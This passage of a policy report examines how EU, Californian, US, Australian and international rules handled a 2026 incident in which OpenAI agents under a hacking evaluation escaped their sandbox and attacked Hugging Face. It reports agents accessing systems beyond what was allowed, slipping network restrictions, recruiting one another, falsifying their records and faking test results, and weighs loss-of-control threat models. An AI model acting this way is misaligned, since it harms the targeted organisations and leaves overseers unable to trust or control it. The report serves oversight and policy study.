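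The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents was already in force in July, but the European Commission gained its enforcement powers only about three weeks after the attack, as the technology news site TNW noted.

It is unclear whether the Act covers unreleased models, and OpenAI could use this as a defence because it never released the model chiefly responsible for the attack, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. OpenAI would have had a much better argument for not reporting the attack if that model had acted alone, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, also took part. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch and Bastians (2026) consider the attack reportable but warn that future incidents may not be.

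OpenAI did report the attack to the Commission's AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, but the article doesn't give the date of the report. It is therefore unclear from the article whether OpenAI met the Code of Practice's five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach. Counted from 20 July, when OpenAI made the connection, the deadline would have fallen on 25 July.

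The AI Office later questioned OpenAI and Anthropic because it found that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays Euronews's reporting.

Two lesser incidents show how much the rules depend on the word "serious". Between 11 May and 2 July, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's turned DseWiki, a German website for software developers, into another message board. Four independent researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). Other independent researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had also targeted RubyGems, a public software registry, in May. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks, and that it could not confirm the claim that they had tried to exploit security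 flaws there.

A Commission spokesman told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on RubyGems by 18 September. Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported the German case. TNW and ABC Color took a statement by another spokesman, Thomas Regnier, as confirmation that it had, but Euractiv later wrote that it had not. In the words quoted, Regnier confirmed "an incident report" without naming the incident, which may explain the difference. He also declined to say when the report arrived.

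Outsiders, not OpenAI or the AI Office, revealed both incidents. A reporting duty works only if the developer notices what its agents are doing and admits that it is serious.

### Why California's law did not apply

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the California governor's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The attack had not killed or injured anyone or caused a catastrophe. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* adds that SB 53 excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

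That exclusion may not apply, because it covers only tests meant to provoke deception. ExploitGym measures hacking, and nobody had asked the agents to falsify their records. California's attorney general could argue that the falsification was reportable deception, but would also have to show that it materially raised the risk of a catastrophe.

The summaries of internal risk that large developers send the state under SB 53 could have warned officials earlier. The state's emergency office, Cal OES, describes these submissions as confidential on its official page, so the public cannot tell whether OpenAI's summaries mentioned the events of May and June. Incident reports are also exempt from public records requests, according to CalMatters (2025), and even the legislators who receive them may see redacted versions. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it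 was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

State senator Scott Wiener believes SB 1047, his earlier bill, would have covered the attack. The bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual outside audits and a means of shutting models down. Wiener is judging his own bill, and a yearly audit could easily have missed behaviour that appeared in May and led to an attack in July. A compulsory shutdown procedure might have helped more, since OpenAI would have had to decide in advance who could use it.

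### Washington and the G7

No federal law required OpenAI to report the attack as an AI safety incident. The June executive order offers voluntary tests shortly before a model's release, but OpenAI never planned to release this one. According to KQED, a company spokesperson said OpenAI had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, without identifying them or giving dates.

Ordinary criminal law also fits the case badly. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that the same intrusion by a foreign state would probably violate the federal law on computer fraud. But that law depends on intent, and no person intended this attack.

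OpenAI can reasonably claim to have met the G7 code's request to share information about dangerous capabilities, because it went public a day after tracing the attack and published a detailed technical report five weeks later. The missed warnings are harder to reconcile with the code's advice to find and mitigate risks throughout development. Nobody checks compliance with the code, so there is no official finding on whether OpenAI followed it.

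### The Australian case

Other developers besides OpenAI have lost track of their agents. Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, and Meta disclosed a breach too. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. That count is probably incomplete, because no country requires developers to tell the public about every such case.

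One incident affected the government of Australia, which is in neither the EU nor the G7. On 18 June, more than three weeks before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered the access in August and notified the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened. A parliamentary hearing followed on 6 October.

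Even counting only from OpenAI's discovery, Australia waited at least ten days and possibly as long as forty. That is longer than the EU's five-day deadline, but the Code does not entitle Australia to a report. Act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that developers must report to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Under SB 53, developers report to California. Even if the EU or California had received a prompt report, Australia would have learned of it only if an official there had chosen to pass it on. The US–China incident channel announced in September serves only those two governments.

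A slow warning about a hacked portal does harm, but the owner can usually still recover by changing passwords and repairing the flaw. If an AI system were copying itself from one country's computers to another's, the same delay could make it impossible to contain.

### Who stopped the training, and who restarted it

OpenAI did both, shutting down the ExploitGym tests on 20 July and stopping all training and use of the research model and the models derived from it on 25 July. Its timeline attributes these decisions to the company without naming a person or committee. The technical report describes a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff, which makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership, and a board committee that oversees safety. It does not identify either as having ordered the stop.

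OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can halt a run and who can approve a restart, which suggests that this was unclear before. For the most severe alerts, responders must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. Under that rule, the on-call staff of 27 June would have needed a reason to let the test continue, rather than a reason to stop it as under the old practice.

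OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model learns from rewards, for its latest models intended for release. The pause lasted two weeks, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. On 26 August OpenAI wrote that its largest planned run was still on hold while it gathered more evidence that its safeguards worked. It restarted that run on 28 August. It may have had good reasons for restarting, but no law required it to show them to anyone first. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

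OpenAI paused some of its work again in September. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in training had got past a network restriction and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused training and other tool-based work with its most capable models until it had better safeguards. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in tests.

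These pauses delayed the companies' work and cost them money, so they count against the claim that a frontier developer will never slow down voluntarily. They also weaken the argument that stopping is technically impractical. But each company chose when to stop and what evidence would justify resuming, and its rivals remained free to continue.

### Inquiries and new commitments

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into the attack. Members of Congress asked OpenAI for key records, with little success by early September, according to Mission Local. Senator Josh Hawley opened his own inquiry that month. On 30 September an official confirmed to Reuters that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, though Axios reported that this investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the attack.

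Companies changed their own rules faster than governments changed the law. OpenAI said the industry had no established standard for disclosing unintended model behaviour, as PYMNTS reported, and in mid-September it introduced an internal framework for reporting such cases sooner. It also asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to TNW's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The White House Accord, which includes a voluntary promise to prevent such intrusions, followed on 29 September. None of these steps gave a government a new legal right to be told about future attacks.

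METR wants outside experts to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and to be allowed to run the models involved and analyse their training data. The largest gap in the July record is that there is no independent account of why OpenAI's staff let the tests continue, and such an investigation would provide one.

### From a hacking incident to extinction

OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot". Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence that it might be the last one people get. The agents did act against their developer's intentions for days, but people could still stop them once they noticed, so this was not a loss of control in the full sense. An argument that runs from this attack to human extinction needs at least four further premises:

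- **Independence.** Future systems would have to keep running without their developer's computers. The July agents depended on OpenAI's machines, and their activity fell as OpenAI's test runs ended.
- **Lasting aims.** They would have to go on resisting human control after the task was over. These agents were trying to pass a test.
- **Failure of stronger safeguards.** OpenAI had left its usual protections off. In a later experiment, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software.
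- **Irreversible harm.** The systems would need some means of killing nearly everyone or permanently disempowering them before people could respond. Stealing code and passwords is a long way from that.

A sceptic can reasonably say that the attack came from a badly designed test, with impossible tasks and the safeguards switched off, and that ordinary security engineering can fix such problems. Hugging Face's own defences stopped the intrusion, which also gives some support to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that outside controls can contain a system with bad aims. But OpenAI's isolation of the agents failed, and its staff did not act on the warnings they had. The second premise may also require less than it seems to, because agents pursuing only a passing score sought wider access, recruited one another and tampered with their records, although nobody had given them a hostile aim.

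## The Council of Europe convention and the United Nations

Like Australia, most countries outside the EU and the G7 depend on what foreign developers and regulators choose to tell them. They could get protection from a treaty open to them, from the United Nations, or from the general rules of international law that already bind every state.

### The Framework Convention

The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is the first legally binding international treaty on AI. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. It opened the convention for signature on 5 September 2024, and the EU, the United States and Britain were among the first to sign. Under the convention, governments agree to keep the development and use of AI "fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law".

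The drafters mainly had present harms in mind. The preamble mentions discrimination, unlawful surveillance and censorship, but the treaty never mentions extinction or loss of control. In its accompanying report, the Council of Europe (2024) explains that the treaty does not regulate AI technologies "as such". That is a reasonable choice for a human rights body, and it should please critics who want the law to deal with present harms first. The treaty does not require governments to apply it to existential risk, but a government could choose to read it that way, since an AI that killed everyone would violate the right to life.

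It would probably rely on Article 16, which requires each party to adopt or keep measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks of AI systems. The measures must take account of how severe and probable a harm is. They must continue throughout a system's life and include monitoring and written records. Where appropriate, they must require tests before a system's first use and after any significant change. Each government must also consider whether it needs a moratorium or ban on uses that it thinks are incompatible with human rights or democracy.

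A government could therefore justify strict measures against a very severe harm even if the harm was improbable. But Article 16 doesn't name the dangers that a test must look for, define an unacceptable level of risk or give a deadline for reporting incidents. The provision on bans concerns uses of AI, such as police use of face recognition, whereas a model that might escape its developer's control is dangerous because of its capabilities, however it is used.

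The treaty's definition of an AI system is broad enough to include general-purpose models, but the treaty sets no compute threshold and places no specific duties on their developers. National laws have mostly not filled that gap. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the rules of twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer, including the EU. Outside the EU, none had a binding law that required a developer to evaluate its model. Only 22% of the provisions it identified were in binding law, and almost none of the public bodies that evaluate models had the power to act on their findings.

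The treaty's exclusions resemble those in the EU's AI Act. It does not cover national defence at all, and a party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security, even if a private company carries them out. If a system also serves other purposes, the treaty still covers it for those purposes. But a government that treats leadership in AI as a matter of national security, as the Trump administration does, could try to exclude much of frontier development.

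The treaty also exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless developers test them in a way that could interfere with human rights. If the treaty had been in force, a government could have argued that this exception covered the test behind the Hugging Face attack, which exposed private data.

The treaty is weakest on private companies, which build nearly all frontier models. It applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each government must "address" the risks but can choose how, and declares its choice when it signs or ratifies. According to the Council of Europe's report, voluntary measures can be enough. The United States could therefore ratify the treaty and name the White House Accord as its measure for frontier developers without passing any law.

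Even these duties do not bind anyone yet. The treaty needs five ratifications, including three from members of the Council of Europe, and by September 2026 only the EU had deposited one, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). The European Parliament had approved the EU's accession by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to the Ukrainian legal news site Sud.ua. The treaty takes effect at the start of the month after a three-month waiting period, so even four more ratifications that September would not have brought it into force before January 2027.

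The international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, whose analysis Portfolio summarises, calls the treaty "expressive hard law". Signing gives a government a reputation for supporting human rights and obliges it only to avoid defeating the treaty's purpose. Ratifying may require a parliamentary vote and new domestic rules. Ratification would also create a conference of the parties, which could gradually settle what the treaty's vague articles require.

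The treaty may be more useful as a foundation for later agreements. Its preamble allows for further instruments on specific issues, and the conference could propose amendments. Governments protected the ozone layer this way. A framework convention of 1985 contained almost no firm limits, and the Montreal Protocol added them two years later. A protocol to the AI treaty could likewise add firm limits for frontier AI. Article 25 would also have parties exchange information, "as appropriate", about risks that arise in research and in private companies, which is the kind of warning Australia lacked. However, China took no part in the negotiations, and a protocol among the treaty's likely members would not cover Chinese developers.

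### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

The United Nations includes China and almost every other state, but its AI bodies study and discuss the technology instead of regulating it. The General Assembly created two of these bodies in August 2025. The 40 experts on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI serve in a personal capacity and publish a yearly report summarising research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The report is meant to inform policy without prescribing it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting where governments and others discuss such findings and compare their approaches. Both bodies' mandates exclude military AI.

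The Panel has addressed frontier risks. On 21 September 2026 it warned that current safeguards were "unravelling" after the Hugging Face attack, according to *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026). In November it issued a brief on helping countries build the capacity to use and test AI. The Dialogue first met in July 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI, according to *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (allAfrica, 2026).

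Neither body can adopt a rule, inspect a company or demand test results, but a scientific panel can still help bring about a treaty. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published its first report in 1990, and governments agreed on a climate convention two years later. But climate scientists could measure the atmosphere themselves, whereas the companies that build frontier models hold much of the evidence about them. For that evidence, the UN Panel will depend on what those companies and the AI security institutes decide to share.

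Excluding military AI made the two bodies easier to create, because no government had to discuss its weapons, but it leaves a serious gap for existential risk. A state could lose control of a model that its armed forces had trained in secret, and the Panel would have no mandate to study that danger.

### The Security Council briefing

The Security Council, by contrast, deals with war and peace and can make decisions that bind every UN member. On 23 September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face briefed the Council. They asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents, according to Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute.

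In 2004 the Security Council used its binding powers against a similar danger, ordering all states to adopt laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. It could in principle order states to make AI developers report dangerous incidents. But the United States and China can each veto such an order, and the day before the briefing, President Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

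### The Bridgetown summit

At the General Assembly's main session that month, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017, according to the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill. To build on this interest, the UN and Barbados held a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. The organisers expected about 150 participants, including a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), which came from the UN's news service. They planned no negotiated text and kept military uses off the agenda.

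At the summit, Guterres asked governments to begin work on a multilateral AI risk management framework. It would contain shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, standards, basic transparency requirements, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models. Countries that could not implement these alone would get help. He wanted governments to develop the framework within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He also asked for more openness about near misses, a weak point of both the EU's and California's rules.

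The framework would be voluntary. Gill said beforehand, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation," and described it as something countries could use to build their own safety institutions. Such a framework can win wide support and might be ready within the year. But independent oversight of frontier models requires access to them before release, and the framework cannot force a company in California or Hangzhou to grant that access. Guterres also leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor would have to pursue the plan for almost all of the year it might take.

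The summit's own document, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, instead emphasises AI capacity in the Global South. According to Xinhua, it urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in that capacity. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados and co-host of the summit, said participants had also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. By 20 November, 32 states had signed such a call from Norway and Finland, up from 22 in September.

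### What safety means to poorer states

A country that buys its AI from abroad has practical reasons to put capacity first. Gill cited World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 cyber incident response teams, while low-income countries have six. Mail & Guardian's *The case for United Nations leadership on AI* (2026) argues that most African countries are consumers of frontier models but may bear a disproportionate share of the fraud, cyber attacks and lost jobs. Models can also fail in places their developers never considered. Homeland Security Newswire's *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?* gives the example of cancer detection systems that misdiagnose patients in the Global South because their training data came from rich countries.

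Poorer states also want a say in the rules. Five of the eleven non-European states that helped negotiate the Framework Convention were Latin American, but Schwab and colleagues note that none came from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia. Cameroon and Ghana joined the drafting committee as observers only in 2025, after the text was final. Kenya and Nigeria took no part in the negotiations, but they are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in the sample of twenty.

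Much of what these countries ask for would also reduce existential risk. An AI system that was copying itself between networks would spread most easily where nobody was watching for it, so a response team in a poor country would protect rich countries too. Testing models in more languages would also protect rich countries. The UN Panel's brief found that models can be less safe in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. If a model refuses in English to explain how to make a pathogen but explains it in one of those languages, anyone with a translation program can get the instructions.

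Poorer states' interests can also conflict with a focus on extinction. Money for computing centres and training does not by itself restrain a developer in another country. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told the summit that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety", but he also wanted it to spread faster in the Global South, where his company sells it. A health minister who hopes AI will make up for a shortage of doctors has good reason to oppose a treaty that delays better models, particularly if she thinks extinction is unlikely. She may also suspect that a cap on development would preserve the lead of the countries that already have the best models. Guterres called AI "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind", and a cap agreed between Washington and Beijing would not reverse that transfer.

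A treaty could limit frontier training without restricting the shared regional pools of chips that participants in Bridgetown proposed to give every country a basic level of computing. For example, a pool of 1,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second, would need about 290 days to train a model large enough to cross the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, and almost eight years to cross California's threshold of 10^26.

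Mottley also agreed that a frontier developer should pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados. She wants every sale of a model to her country to include a "kill switch", a right to cut off access to the developer's models in an emergency. This would help if ministries or banks in Barbados were running a faulty model. It would not stop an agent on a server abroad from attacking a bank there, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face also came from outside. Barbados, with fewer than 300,000 people, is also too small a market to impose such terms alone. President Macron has proposed that larger markets admit only companies that accept the principles of his Paris Call, which the next section covers.

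### The autonomous-weapons talks and the problem of consensus

A small state has the most formal power when every country must agree to a text, because it can block the text as easily as a large state can. The talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, show the drawback of this rule. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. The treaty's review conference in November 2026 ended with an agreement to keep talking, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026).

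Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, said the vast majority of countries had wanted to start negotiating a binding treaty immediately. He blamed the consensus rule for an "empty agreement" in the fourteenth year of talks. The institute campaigns for such a treaty, so its view of the outcome is partisan, and Tegmark did not name the countries that objected or give their reasons. Still, fourteen years without a treaty is strong evidence that requiring consensus can stall talks on a military technology while armies adopt it.

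Autonomous weapons are only partly comparable to existential risk from AI. An army can use autonomous weapons without much danger to its own country, and it loses an advantage if it gives them up while its rivals keep them. An AI that nobody controlled would also threaten the country that built it, so even rivals have a common interest in preventing one. This should make agreement easier if governments believe the danger is real. But they would give up more by limiting frontier AI, since the same models bring commercial and scientific gains as well as military ones.

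Tegmark wants frustrated states to take the issue to a forum where a few objectors cannot block them. The General Assembly can open treaty negotiations by majority vote, as it did for the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. No state with nuclear weapons has joined that treaty. An AI treaty with 150 members but without the United States and China would have the same defect, because nearly all frontier developers are in those two countries. Limits on development depend far more on the consent of a few governments than on the number of signatures. Talks among only those governments might also move faster, but countries such as Barbados would have no part in writing the rules.

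### What general international law already requires

States have some duties even without a new treaty. Most international rules are general enough to cover new technologies, according to a commentary on the legal website Just Security. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, has held that the law on the use of force applies to weapons of every kind. A long-standing rule also requires states to prevent activities on their territory from causing significant harm to other states.

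This is a duty of due diligence. A state must take the care one can reasonably expect of a government with its knowledge and means, but it doesn't have to guarantee that no harm occurs. If an AI system developed in the United States caused a disaster in Brazil, the disaster alone would not put the United States in breach. Brazil would have to show that the US government could have foreseen the danger, had reasonable means of reducing it and failed to use them.

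AI companies' warnings make it harder to call the danger unforeseeable. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, argue that urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI are needed in response to these warnings. But a chief executive's warning does not by itself create a legal duty, and a government can reply that experts disagree or that companies exaggerate to impress investors. The duty of due diligence also does not specify which tests a government should require or when to halt a training run.

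Climate law offers the closest precedent. In its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice found that states must use all means at their disposal to prevent activities under their control from causing significant climate harm. In practice this means regulating private companies, according to E-International Relations' *Climate Justice after the ICJ* (2025), and a state in breach may have to stop the conduct and pay full reparation. By analogy, a state with frontier AI developers would have to regulate them. The analogy is uncertain because the court could draw on climate treaties and decades of shared science, neither of which exists for frontier AI.

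Human rights law may require more. The German law professor Silja Vöneky argues in Sonntagsblatt's *KI-Rechtsexpertin Silja Vöneky* that states must examine and reduce massive risks even when their probability is low or unclear, because they have a duty to protect life as well as to refrain from taking it. If she is right, a government cannot justify inaction by saying that the probability of extinction is unknown. She also considers it unclear whether the company, its home state or both would be liable for massive damage abroad. Vöneky believes that lawyers could readily turn an agreed limit on AI into a treaty, but that the political will to set one is missing.

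These duties are hard to enforce against the states that matter most. The court can hear a case between two states only if both accept its jurisdiction, and neither the United States nor China accepts it in general. Smaller states could instead persuade the General Assembly to ask for an advisory opinion on AI, as Vanuatu and others did on climate change. No country can veto such a request, and the opinion could set out what due diligence requires before any harm occurs. However, the opinion would not be binding, and the one on climate took more than two years.

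### Answers to the six questions

| | Framework Convention | UN bodies and the proposed framework | General international law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which risks? | Harm to human rights, democracy and the rule of law; extinction only if a government reads it in | Civilian AI risks, including frontier models; military AI only in the Security Council | Significant cross-border harm of any kind |
| When do duties begin? | Once the treaty is in force, at the design stage, with an exemption for most research | There are no legal duties | As soon as a state can foresee serious harm |
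| Who checks? | National oversight bodies; parties also report to one another | The Panel reviews available evidence; Guterres wants independent oversight of advanced models | International courts, if the states involved accept their jurisdiction |
| Who can stop development? | Only national governments, which must consider bans on some uses | Only the Security Council, and any permanent member can veto | The developer's home state |
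| Who is bound? | States that ratify; companies only through national measures | Nobody, unless the Security Council decides otherwise | Every state, but not companies directly |
| Does it keep pace? | Broad wording ages slowly, but amendments need the parties' agreement | The Panel reports yearly; Guterres wants the framework within a year | The rules adapt to new technology, but court opinions take years |

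## The Paris Call and Britain's proposal for the G20

In November 2026 France and Britain each launched an international initiative on frontier AI outside the UN. France published a declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, on 9 November. Three weeks later Britain proposed an agreement among the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. Neither initiative is binding. Both resume work that governments began at a series of AI summits in 2023 and largely dropped in 2025.

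### The summits from 2023 to 2025

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The policy researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh writes in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that Bletchley was unique in taking seriously, at least implicitly, AI companies' stated aim of building artificial general intelligence. China took part, and governments set up the panel that writes the International AI Safety Report.

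The companies' promises became more specific at the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen developers, including the Chinese company Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework, to define the point at which a severe risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that point. Governments recognised that they had a role in identifying such thresholds, according to CFG's *AI risk thresholds policy recommendations for the AI Action Summit*.

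The companies have mostly written the documents they promised. The number of AI companies with risk management frameworks more than doubled in 2025, but the International AI Safety Report (2025) found that the frameworks' effectiveness in practice remained uncertain. There has been less progress on the promise about intolerable risk, since companies still choose their own thresholds and governments have not agreed on a common one.

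By the next full summit, in Paris in February 2025, attention had shifted away from safety. France renamed it the AI Action Summit, and President Emmanuel Macron used it to announce €109 billion of private investment. Ó hÉigeartaigh reports that speakers dismissed existential risk as science fiction from the opening address onwards. Researchers and companies presented their work on safety frameworks in hotels around the city, because the official programme had no place for it. US Vice President JD Vance told the summit he was "not here to talk about AI safety".

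About 60 countries signed the Paris summit's closing statement. Olson writes in *Paris AI summit's pinky promises aren't enough to keep us safe* that it does almost nothing for safety. The United States and Britain refused to sign. Britain wanted more clarity on global governance and harder questions of national security. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute said the summit should have turned the Bletchley and Seoul promises into requirements to test new systems before release and share the results.

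Ó hÉigeartaigh drew a different lesson and advised governments to stop attaching extreme risks to broad summits about growth and inclusion, and to handle them through a narrower process that Washington would find less threatening. He also thought a major security incident might revive interest, and in 2026 several did. On 21 September, two months after the Hugging Face attack, 22 leaders endorsed the call from Finland and Norway to keep frontier models under control. The leaders of France and Britain were not among them. *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that the 22 also want UN members to consider creating an international body that would write common standards, help check compliance and convene governments once a model's capabilities pass an agreed level.

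### What the Paris Call contains

The Paris Call has three main commitments, on evaluation, incidents and responsibility. Its preamble builds on the Seoul commitments, the G7's Hiroshima process and the Finnish–Norwegian call. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) also describes an urgent need for quick results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification".

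Governments, researchers and developers promise a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks. The tests will focus particularly on cyber attacks, nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical threats, and loss of control, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). The signatories plan to use the existing international network of AI security institutes. They will publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public database. The G7's questionnaire has no question about such results.

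The signatories promise better early warnings and reports of incidents, including possible losses of control. They will also study a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation on incidents, but that promise gives a country such as Australia no right to a warning. Governments plan to open confidential channels for whistleblowers to report systemic risks without fear of retaliation. Such a channel might have helped before the Hugging Face attack, when OpenAI employees noticed the first warning signs.

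On responsibility, developers promise to disclose what they know about their models' capabilities, limitations and risks, and to let qualified independent experts evaluate them. They also promise to strengthen internal oversight and to have a means of shutting models down. Governments promise to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders.

The shutdown promise is useful but limited. OpenAI could already switch off its agents before the July attack, but its staff did not act on the warnings. A shutdown mechanism therefore needs a rule about who must use it and on what evidence. The mechanism also works only on computers that the developer controls, so it would not stop a model that had copied itself elsewhere.

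### Who attended and who signed

About 50 people, most of them by video, joined the meeting where Macron presented the declaration. Several of the governments that took part did not sign, so some reports overstate support for it.

| | Took part on 9 November | Had signed by 10 November |
|---|---|---|
| Heads of state or government | France, Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone | France, Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway |
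| United States | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent | No |
| Companies | Executives of seven, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI, Synthesia |

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the signatories, and dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken* lists the leaders who took part. Macron later spoke of 18 leaders. More governments may have joined after the first reports, since the declaration is open to new signatories, but his figure may also include leaders who support the Call but haven't signed it.

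China, Google and Meta had not signed by 10 November either, and xAI is not on the list of companies. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had signed both the Paris Call and the White House Accord. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported closer exchanges on risk assessment but stressed that states could oversee models in different ways, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The list of participants included no EU representative, although the EU has stronger powers over frontier models than any other authority in the G7.

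These absences matter more for some promises than for others. A Canadian ministry can learn from OpenAI's test results even if Google publishes none. But if OpenAI delayed a dangerous model because of the Call, Google, Meta and every Chinese developer would still be free to release theirs.

### Would market access give the Call force?

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, says the Call is too weak, and the evidence supports that criticism. Stanciuc reports that the Call has no shared risk limits, and the French presidency's announcement included no timetable or sanctions. Governments and companies had discussed shared risk limits at Seoul two and a half years earlier, so the Call shows little progress on this point.

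Macron has suggested that access to markets should depend on accepting the Call's principles. This would answer part of the criticism, because a company that refused outside testing would lose customers. It would also reward companies for signing, whereas now a signatory accepts scrutiny that its rivals avoid.

France could hardly impose such a condition alone, because it shares a single market with 26 other countries and the AI Act already sets the main terms on which developers can sell frontier models there. The EU would probably have to adopt the condition, ideally together with Canada, Japan and Britain. The principles would also need to be more precise, since a customs officer or regulator cannot check whether a company has "strengthened" its oversight. Even then, the condition would not affect a model that the developer uses only internally.

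### Burnham's Manchester Compact

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, first promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in a speech to the UN on 22 September. He wanted countries to agree on "a single set of global principles and standards", according to NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027*. His model was the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis, when it formed small working groups to draw up principles that each country then applied, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026).

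He gave more detail to a parliamentary committee on 30 November, citing the AI Security Institute's warning that AI might outpace human control. He wants the G20 to agree on a "Manchester Compact". Its four guardrails appear in the government's own statement, 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*:

- **Control.** AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
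- **Transparency.** Developers tell governments and the public about the risks they know of, and report incidents quickly.
- **Independent verification.** Outside experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- **Benefit.** AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

If governments took the first guardrail literally, it could block the development of much more capable systems. The institute has doubts about current safety techniques, so a developer might be unable to show that such a system does what people want. A strict regulator would then have to refuse permission to build it. Burnham has not proposed that. According to Al Bayan, a newspaper in the United Arab Emirates, the plan is to set internationally agreed limits on acceptable risk, not to halt development. The four guardrails do not yet include a limit on acceptable risk.

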